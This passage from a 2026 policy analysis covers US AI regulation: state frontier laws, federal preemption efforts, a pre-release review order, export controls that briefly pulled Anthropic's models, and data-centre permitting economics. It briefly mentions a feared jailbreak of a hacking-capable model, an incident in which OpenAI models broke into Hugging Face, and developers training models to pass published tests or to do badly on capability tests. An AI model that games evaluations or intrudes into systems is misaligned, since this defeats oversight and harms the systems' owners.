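Its first argument is that a company told to prevent unequal outcomes will end up treating people differently by race or sex, and that the state is responsible for this. A court that accepted this argument would cast doubt on federal employment law, which has restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects since 1971. Its second argument, against the exemption for diversity efforts, is more promising because the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions in 2023. But a judge who agreed might strike down only the exemption. SB 53 does not classify anyone by race or sex, so neither argument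 would work against it.

### Whether the threat was enough

States passed slightly fewer AI laws after the order. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the other 21 were still in session, including California.

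If the broadband threat had worked, states with more money at stake should have held back, but Babwah Brennen found no clear pattern by broadband money or by party. States without a new AI law had been allocated $921 million on average, against $742 million for the others. However, that gap depended on California, which had not yet passed an AI law in 2026, though it was widely expected to. Counting California among the states with laws reverses the gap, to an average of $874 million for those states against $780 million for the rest. Republican-controlled states were nearly as likely as Democratic ones to have passed an AI law, at 61% against 69%.

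The threat may have done more to change the subjects of the laws. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and 28 on data centres, and the order had told the president's advisers to leave child safety and data centres out of their bill. Both subjects were already popular, so legislators might have chosen them anyway. Almost all broad bills against algorithmic discrimination, the kind the order attacked, failed. But governors had been vetoing or blocking such bills before the order, so it is hard to say how many would have passed without it.

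Colorado is the best evidence that federal pressure worked. The state failed to fix its AI law in 2025, then replaced it within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributed the replacement bill partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But Polis had wanted changes since 2024 and had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and his working group released its draft three weeks before xAI sued. The suit probably had more effect on the timing of the change, and perhaps on the votes of legislators who had resisted it, than on its direction.

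The order did not stop states from passing frontier AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, in a weaker form than the legislature had passed, but the industry had already been fighting the original version for months. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously, with the audits that New York and California had dropped. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) quoted her and found no indication that the White House had sued a state or withheld money.

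Other states did less. Connecticut took only the whistleblower protections from the New York and California model, and no fourth state had passed a full frontier law by July. Some legislators may have been afraid of losing federal money, but most states had not passed such a law before the order either. A trade group for technology companies still thought state AI regulation was growing overall, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), published on 1 December. The group has an interest in emphasising this growth, but its account is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from state regulation.

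## Federal control over model releases

While the Justice Department was attacking state AI rules as too burdensome, other federal officials began to influence when developers could release their models. None of the three state frontier laws gives a regulator that power. In June 2026 federal officials made Anthropic take two models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. They used legal compulsion only against Anthropic, and lawyers dispute whether the power they relied on covered AI models.

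### A change of course

Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and did so when he returned to office. His administration became more cautious after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit security flaws in major software by itself. Anthropic shared the model with about 50 organisations so they could fix their systems, and the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about the effect on the financial sector, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to his concerns, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

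On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. The White House also prepared an executive order and invited AI executives to the signing. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

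The draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. Opponents said this would slow American companies in the race with China, and some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Trump signed the order on 2 June with the period cut to 30 days. Sacks dropped his opposition after the cut, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

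### What the June order provides

Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities and consulting other officials. Coverage does not depend on how much computing was used in training, so a small model that is good at hacking might be covered, while a much larger one that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, but Tillipman pointed out that the director can decide without being asked.

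The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* noted that the order sets no limit on how long these partners may have the model before the public gets it, although many press accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release.

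The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to design the process. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 model assessments, got only a consulting role. Tillipman thought the government should have kept CAISI central to the process, with the NSA supplying classified information about threats. The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies were ready, since CISA had lost a third of its staff and the Treasury lacked expertise in AI risks beyond banking.

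The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order invokes no specific statute, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without statutory authority. A developer could therefore legally refuse to take part, or release a model after 30 days even if the testers had not finished or still had objections, although the Brennan Center warned that the developer might face retaliation.

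OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order. Tillipman suggested that they expected to help write the details, preferred a voluntary system to a mandatory one, and wanted more federal contracts.

### Anthropic's 18 days

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Its letter to Anthropic on 12 June required an export licence before any foreign national could use the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

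The government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Officials feared that a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, would give anyone access to Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon had apparently warned them about the jailbreak.

According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce also relied on a regulation about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. It can use these powers to require a licence by writing to a single company. According to Just Security, it has often done so to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

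Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the letter, and people who wilfully break export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. It could have argued in court that Commerce had misused the law. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model, so it is unclear what Anthropic was exporting. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considered whether the answers could be the export, but found that the letter targeted the models. It added that Commerce has said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Anthropic complied rather than go to court, and the dispute ended without settling whether Commerce had misused the law.

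Anthropic also disputed the danger. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the model found a few minor, already known flaws in the demonstration the company reviewed, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if Commerce applied the same standard to everyone, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This was the company's own account, but the government published no rival account of the evidence with its letter. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute.

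Commerce partly eased the restriction for trusted partners in late June, and on 30 June it told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access resumed on 1 July. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global reported.

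### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June. Instead, it offered a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI launched the model widely the next day, 13 days after the preview.

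The request had no known statutory basis, and OpenAI could have refused it without breaking any law. But the request came two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, and OpenAI knew it might receive one too. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

Government records suggest that this was more than a single favour. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an official index listing 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that cleared trusted partners for early access to a covered model. So officials were approving who could use a new model about five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern these approvals.

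### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they went over it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House decided to show it only to participating companies, and the June order did not require wider disclosure.

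Little is known about the document's content. It is seven pages long and includes a statement that it does not restrict open models, which anyone can download, once developers have released them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source saying that the document relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The document's authority comes from the June order, so companies may legally refuse to take part.

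Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on 1 September for disclosure of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. In the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objected that the government had set up the process without any legal authority. That objection is strong if companies have no real choice, but officials do not generally need a new statute to examine a model that a company freely offers them.

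On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. It argued that releasing them could cause grave damage to national security, and that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Tillipman accepted that the tests themselves should stay secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test. But that reason does not justify hiding how long a review may take or who makes the final decision. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had urged the White House to publish the framework.

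The administration continued to rely on voluntary promises. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the commitment as keeping federal policy self-regulatory.

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner made the fullest case that federal control over model releases amounts to licensing, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and controls the date of public release. In his view, the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Conner also wrote the October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so it adds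 little independent support.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that a supposedly voluntary programme had become a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to qualify. This is evidence that the view is not merely partisan, since the foundation leans right and the Center for American Progress leans left.

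Tillipman argued that government contracts could make the framework compulsory without any threat from Commerce. An agency buying AI could first give bidders credit for participating, then require participation, and main contractors could pass the requirement on to their suppliers. Federal security checks for cloud services similarly began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to the government, and later entered a statute.

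The companies had also seen that a dispute with a federal customer could hurt a company. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional and temporarily blocked it.

The administration's main answer is the June order, which describes the framework as voluntary and says it does not create a licensing requirement. Kessler said Commerce had followed the procedure the law required for the export controls. A senior official told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, was "fixing a problem".

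The administration is right that developers do not strictly need a licence. Anthropic released Fable 5 after officials had asked it to wait, and the release was lawful. But the government then took the model off sale, and OpenAI agreed to the next request. Developers that want to keep their models on sale now have good reason to get the government's consent before release. That incentive depends heavily on the Commerce Department's export powers, and would be much weaker if a court held that using a model over the internet is not an export.

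Another explanation for companies' cooperation, from Just Security, is that leading developers may benefit from a system they helped design and that makes it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. This may explain why the industry complained so little about the June order, but it does not fit the withdrawal of Fable 5, which Anthropic opposed.

### Federal control and state transparency laws

The federal measures gave companies fewer procedural protections than California's SB 53.

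| | SB 53 | August framework | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | In the statute | None; the threshold is classified | None |
| Notice | Three months from signing to taking effect | Shown to invited companies only | None; it applied at once |
| Appeal | The state must sue, and the company can defend itself in court | No enforceable rights under the order | A licence application; limited court review |
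| Equal treatment | The same thresholds for every developer | Uninvited companies cannot see the rules | Applied to one company's two models |

Court review of the letter would have been limited because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual challenges to agency action. A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The best defence of Commerce's failure to give notice is urgency, since three months' notice would be useless if attackers could use a flaw in a released model the same night. But Commerce could have explained its reasons to Anthropic and offered a prompt hearing. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a hearing, and the Senate draft would let them challenge a blocked release in court.

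The evidence on whether the government treated AI companies equally is mixed. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, Commerce restricted Anthropic for an ability that OpenAI was selling freely. Some observers suspected retaliation for Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department, but allies of the administration denied this. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence that officials were worried about hacking abilities in general, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order.

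### Costs and benefits

Anthropic lost its best models for 18 days and had to withdraw a product that it said hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI had a shorter delay and could still serve its partners. These delays affected sales more than training, though Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to the models.

Uncertainty may matter more than the lost days. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who could become a trusted partner. Companies also had to work out whom to satisfy, because Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were all involved, and Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about the response. Foreign governments have less reason to build on American models if Washington can cut off access overnight. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the sudden loss of the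 models abroad undermined the administration's programme for exporting American AI.

Defenders say the controls gave the government time to prepare. The official whom Transformer cited said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. Forlini reported that officials also worked with Anthropic to improve security before the models returned. Both would be benefits if a dangerous jailbreak existed, but Anthropic said it had received no evidence of one that had led to harm. There is no public evidence that the controls prevented an attack.

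Controls on release also miss dangers that arise earlier. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, happened during testing. The June order lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, but it does not require the developer to report what happens during its own tests.

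## What the exemptions and the preemption fights have changed in frontier development

Easier federal rules could speed up frontier development by letting companies open large data centres sooner. State laws, and federal attempts to override them, could change how carefully companies test, document and release models. There is little evidence so far for either effect, partly because most of the measures are newer than the data centres where companies trained the models on sale in 2026.

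### How long a large site takes

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its first data covered sites of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more, about seven times the size of the 140-megawatt site in the earlier example. These projects took between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

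These times leave out much of the waiting that the exemptions are meant to shorten. Epoch AI measures from when it first sees land clearing or construction, and by then a developer may have spent a year or more on zoning, grid studies and air permits. EPA's May proposal would let developers lay foundations before they have an air permit, which could make the measured times longer because measurement would start earlier. The dates are also approximate. For example, Epoch usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

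Trump's permitting order was only 16 months old in early December 2026, so companies can hardly have trained any 2026 model at a site that exists because of it. A two-year project that broke ground the day after he signed the order would open in July 2027. The first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus will probably open in January 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The order may, however, have helped some projects that were already under way.

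The growth of the largest sites does not show an obvious effect either. Epoch found that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3 times a year), and that record computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3 times a year). Both trends began about a year before the order. If growth has been steady since, the simplest explanation is that the order has done little so far, but it may also have offset longer grid queues and stronger local opposition.

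### Which delays the exemptions address

| Source of delay | Typical length | What federal measures do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid study | About nine months in some regions | FERC wants 60 to 90 days; PJM has proposed a one-year review that also covers power plants |
| Network upgrades | Often several years | New kinds of service let some sites connect before the upgrades are finished |
| Air permit for a major source | Up to a year after a complete application | EPA has proposed letting developers start some building while they wait |
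| Local freeze | Usually six to 18 months | Nothing |
| Chips, transformers and turbines | Varies | Very little |
| Fitting out a finished building | About five months | Nothing |

Epoch concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. However, it also estimated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so the industry may depend more on lenders from now on.

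Equipment is likely to matter more as sites grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that developers once needed only to rent a small amount of computing power, but by the 2020s had to negotiate at length to buy tens of thousands of chips. To grow further, they need new data centres and more chip factories. An air permit for a data centre does not speed up the construction of chip factories.

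A rule saves time only if it shortens the step that a site is waiting for. Suppose the buildings for a 140-megawatt site take 18 months, the grid study takes nine months and the grid upgrades take another 36. Suppose also that a major-source air permit takes 12 months and installing gas turbines takes nine more.

- With full grid service, the site has power after 45 months. Cutting the study to three months brings that down to 39.
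- With its own gas plant, the site has power after 21 months. If the developer can lay pads and pipes while it waits for the permit, and saves three months of installation that way, the site opens after 18.
- With interruptible grid service, the site can connect after nine months, when the study ends. It still opens after 18, because the buildings are not ready before then.

In this example, interruptible service saves 27 months, the faster study saves six and early construction saves three. A shorter NEPA review saves time only if the project needs a federal decision. The durations are assumptions, but the ranking would probably be the same wherever upgrades take years. FERC's connection reforms could therefore speed up sites more than anything EPA has proposed. Many of those reforms are still proposals, and PJM's interim service covers only data centres beside power plants.

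### Sites that moved faster or had to wait

The clearest case of a site gaining time from a lenient rule is xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch describes as the world's largest AI data centre. xAI gained roughly eight months by running its gas turbines before Mississippi issued a permit. It could do so because of the state's reading of existing law, which a federal judge has since rejected, not because of the federal exemptions.

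Vantage's campuses in San Antonio probably also saved time by using gas plants with minor-source permits. However, FERC's rejection of the Susquehanna plan in November 2024 delayed extra power for a data centre that was already beside a nuclear plant.

State policy can change quickly, as it did in Texas. Companies plan gigawatt-scale sites there because the state has abundant natural gas and less "red tape" (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI data centers*). In June 2026 the state's utility regulator was preparing to vote on a faster way to approve power for data centres (Cobler 2026, *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*). By early August, Governor Greg Abbott had ordered an audit of every data centre in the state's connection queue and warned that the state could deny grid access to projects that did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects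 on local communities (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

New connections stopped during the audit. ERCOT aimed to finish by December and said the pause could affect its long-term demand forecasts (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). It planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

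The audit may eventually help serious developers, because engineers will no longer have to plan for projects that nobody intends to build. In the meantime, a developer with money and customers has to wait alongside the speculators. If it had already bought $3 billion of chips, a four-month wait would waste about $200 million. The federal measures could not prevent this delay, because FERC does not regulate connections to the ERCOT grid. EPA's rules could help only a developer willing to generate its own power.

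Developers frustrated by one state are more likely to choose another state than another country. Epoch calculates that 30 gigawatts, roughly what PJM expects data centres to add to demand by 2030, is about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's. It expects the United States and China to supply that much power more easily than most countries.

### From computing power to better models

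A site that opens earlier gives its owner more computing power, but developers also improve their models by using that power more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less computing power to reach the same capability. If a new training method is twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally good model with half as many chips, or a better one with all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of benchmarks.

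The safety report estimates that the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimates efficiency gains of about sixfold a year.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms even more of the credit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. Overestimating the computing power behind a model leads people to underestimate the contribution of better algorithms. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important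 resource" for AI research.

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. If each of 100,000 chips can do 10^15 operations a second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, the 140-megawatt site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A developer therefore does not need a gigawatt campus for a run of that size, but would need one for larger runs, or to serve customers and run many experiments at the same time.

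### What a three-month delay costs

If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency improves sixfold, its effective compute, meaning the amount it would have needed with its old methods, grows 24-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows Anthropic's spending on computing growing at close to that fourfold rate, although the spending also covers computing for customers and experiments.

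Now suppose that all growth in computing power stops for three months while algorithms keep improving.

1. In three months, training compute would have grown by a factor of about 1.4. At the end of the halt, the developer therefore has 1.4 times less effective compute than it had planned.
2. Once growth resumes at 24-fold a year, the developer gains a factor of 1.4 in about six weeks.
3. It therefore reaches each level of capability about six weeks late, and it stays six weeks behind unless it builds faster than it had planned.

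The delay to models is shorter than the delay to construction because computing power drives only part of the progress. The delay to models equals the length of the halt multiplied by computing power's share of the growth, measured in logarithms, which here is log 4 divided by log 24, or about 44%.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag after a three-month halt |
|---|---|---|
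| 4 times | 6 times | About 6 weeks |
| 5 times | 6 times | About 6 weeks |
| 5 times | 2 times | About 9 weeks |
| 2.6 times | 6 times | About 4½ weeks |

The last row uses Epoch's estimate of one year's growth in AI computing capacity, which is slower than the growth in the largest training runs.

By the same arithmetic, if faster grid studies brought every new site into service six months sooner, a developer would reach each level of capability about 11 weeks sooner. That estimate is generous, since some sites are waiting for something other than a grid study. A late site would also usually delay a developer less than a complete halt would, because most of the developer's other capacity would keep growing.

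### What the calculation leaves out

Its biggest omission is that experiments need computing power too. Researchers find better algorithms by trying out ideas, many of which fail, and a shortage of chips limits how many they can try. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that captures this:

Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

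In this model, doubling research compute while holding labour fixed makes software progress about 37% faster. If the developer in the example has 1.4 times less research compute than planned, its software progress slows by about 14%. If the shortfall persists, the developer will be about ten weeks behind, instead of six, a year after the halt. The exponents are assumptions, so the ten-week figure roughly indicates how much experiments could add to the delay.

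AI systems now do some of this research, which makes the balance between labour and computing harder to judge. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Tadepalli says METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also want to give them more chips, and that AI's share falls below half once this extra computing is counted separately.

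If Tadepalli is right, data centres and the rules that speed up or slow down their construction matter more to the pace of progress than the six-week figure suggests. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Some algorithms also work much better in large training runs than in small ones, so a halt in computing growth might slow algorithmic progress as well. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes a small run 1.1 times more efficient and a much larger one four times more efficient. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, which he guesses they do.

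The yearly rates may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. These data do not show how much of the change came from better algorithms and how much from more computing. The change came too early for EPA's proposals or FERC's June orders to explain it.

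Companies can reduce the effect of a late data centre by moving chips between training, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power. Regular figures from every large developer would make it much easier to tell whether a late site had slowed research or only made customers wait.

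### What has changed in companies' conduct

SB 53 has changed the legal position of frontier developers more clearly than their behaviour. The largest companies already published safety frameworks, but since January 2026 a company that violates its own framework also violates state law. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of doing this.

The effects of state laws are hard to isolate because every large developer came under SB 53 on the same day and much else happened in 2026. For example, in early July Illinois made independent audits compulsory from 2028. Later that month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in September six companies promised the White House that they would undergo independent audits. The companies may have been preparing for the Illinois requirement, responding to the intrusion or trying to head off federal legislation.

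The federal government caused the known changes to release dates, namely the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models and the delay to GPT-5.6. SB 53 is unlikely to cause such a delay, because a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model.

The state frontier laws also give companies little reason to move. To escape New York's law, a developer would have to move its staff out of the state and stop offering its models there. But a developer can avoid a local freeze or a slow permit by building its data centre somewhere else, and still serve the same customers.

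None of the cases described here shows that a state law made a developer test more, hire more safety staff, delay a release or relocate. The laws must have created some work for staff, such as preparing incident reports and running an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. But a company that enlarged its safety team may have done so because its models became more dangerous. A change in testing would be hard to trace to California's or New York's law, because neither requires any particular test.

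Developers that expected Congress or the courts to remove SB 53 might have put off preparing for it, but large ones would have gained little by waiting, since the main federal bill would require much the same documents. Trump also signed his order against state AI laws only three weeks before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI still published a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

Federal pressure had a clearer effect in Colorado, but the law there mainly covered decisions such as hiring and lending, so replacing it changed little for companies that train frontier models.

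Ziosi describes SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Researchers could test its effects by comparing large developers, which face penalties, with smaller frontier developers, which do not. They could also check whether companies' promises became more specific or vaguer after January 2026, since a company can now be sued for breaking them.

### What compliance costs

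SB 53 does not require companies to report what they spend on compliance, so a reliable figure would have to come from their own accounts. If, for example, a large developer employs 20 people full-time on the state laws, at $500,000 each per year, it spends $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the point at which SB 53's heavier duties begin, and 0.2% for one with $5 billion. Leaving $3 billion of chips idle for six days also costs about $10 million.

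If the true cost were ten times higher, a company at the threshold would spend a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while the largest developers would still barely notice the expense. Critics of the laws therefore have a stronger case for companies just above the threshold than for OpenAI or Google. Most of the cost comes from the first law, since the other two require nearly the same documents.

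### The 10^26-operation line

Kaplan's figure for Claude raises a more basic problem for the state laws, because most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below the threshold in all three laws. *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's total includes reinforcement learning. California also counts reinforcement learning, so there is no obvious gap between Anthropic's count and the law's.

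Anthropic may still be subject to the laws. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. If one of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must publish and follow a framework. But the duties to publish a report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents apply only to frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release a leading model below the threshold without having to publish a report on it under California law, while also selling models above it. Anthropic published safety reports on its models before SB 53 and may well continue, but for models below the threshold it would be doing so voluntarily.

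The compute threshold will exclude increasingly capable models if training efficiency keeps improving. At a sixfold improvement each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in January 2027 and 2.8 × 10^24 a year later. Matching a model that took three times the threshold would require less than the threshold after about seven months. A new company could then match an older frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, and it would have no obligations under any of the three laws.

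backslashN drew a wider conclusion, that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing sites would become harder to enforce. Nesov was less worried, because the most dangerous capabilities may still need more than 10^26 operations. His estimates are guesses from outside the companies, but the disagreement matters for state law too. If the dangerous capabilities appear only in the largest models, the present line could still cover the models that matter most for some time.

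Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but reducing it tenfold to 10^25 would offset only about 15 months of growth at the sixfold annual rate. It would also bring in more models that pose little danger. They could instead cover every new model from a developer above a certain size, or decide coverage by testing what a model can do. A size rule is easy to check but would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they need skilled testers, and developers could train models to do badly on them.

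Regulators would also struggle to check a company's count, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. A regulator that relied on outside estimates for Claude would probably have overcounted the Anthropic models that were covered.

New York's regulator may be able to respond by writing a rule, while California would need new legislation. The FRONTIER Act would make the problem harder to fix, because under it the threshold could be raised but not lowered.

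## Should companies set their own pace?

No American law limits how fast a company may improve its models. The three state frontier laws regulate safety plans and reports, and since June 2026 federal officials have sometimes influenced when a model goes on sale. Otherwise a frontier developer decides for itself when to train a model and how long to test it. There are three main positions on whether this should continue.

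- Companies decide how fast to build and release, and answer afterwards to customers and courts. The best-known advocate is David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chairs the president's council of science advisers.
- One national rule binds every developer, and states may not add to it. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want this for the main rules on catastrophic risk.
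- National and state rules both apply, so a state may go further than Congress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

These positions are about who decides, and people who hold the same one can still disagree about how fast development should go. A national rule could be too weak to slow anyone down, while Anthropic delayed a training run in November although no law required it to.

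### The case for company discretion

The argument from competition with China has three premises: American developers are only slightly ahead, a binding American rule would slow them but not their Chinese rivals, and the world would be worse off if China led. The Trump administration relies on all three. Amodei accepts the first and third. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months.

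The importance of the second premise depends on the rule. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has modelled such a wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That would use up 30% to 80% of the lead Amodei describes. A few weeks of safety tests would use up far less, so the China argument is strong against a year's halt but weak against modest rules.

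Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, so no American lead is long enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, he would have the country resume research as slowly as it could without losing. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than an agreement on pace.

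The China argument also does little to support company discretion, because it is an argument for speed and counts against a voluntary delay as much as a compulsory one.

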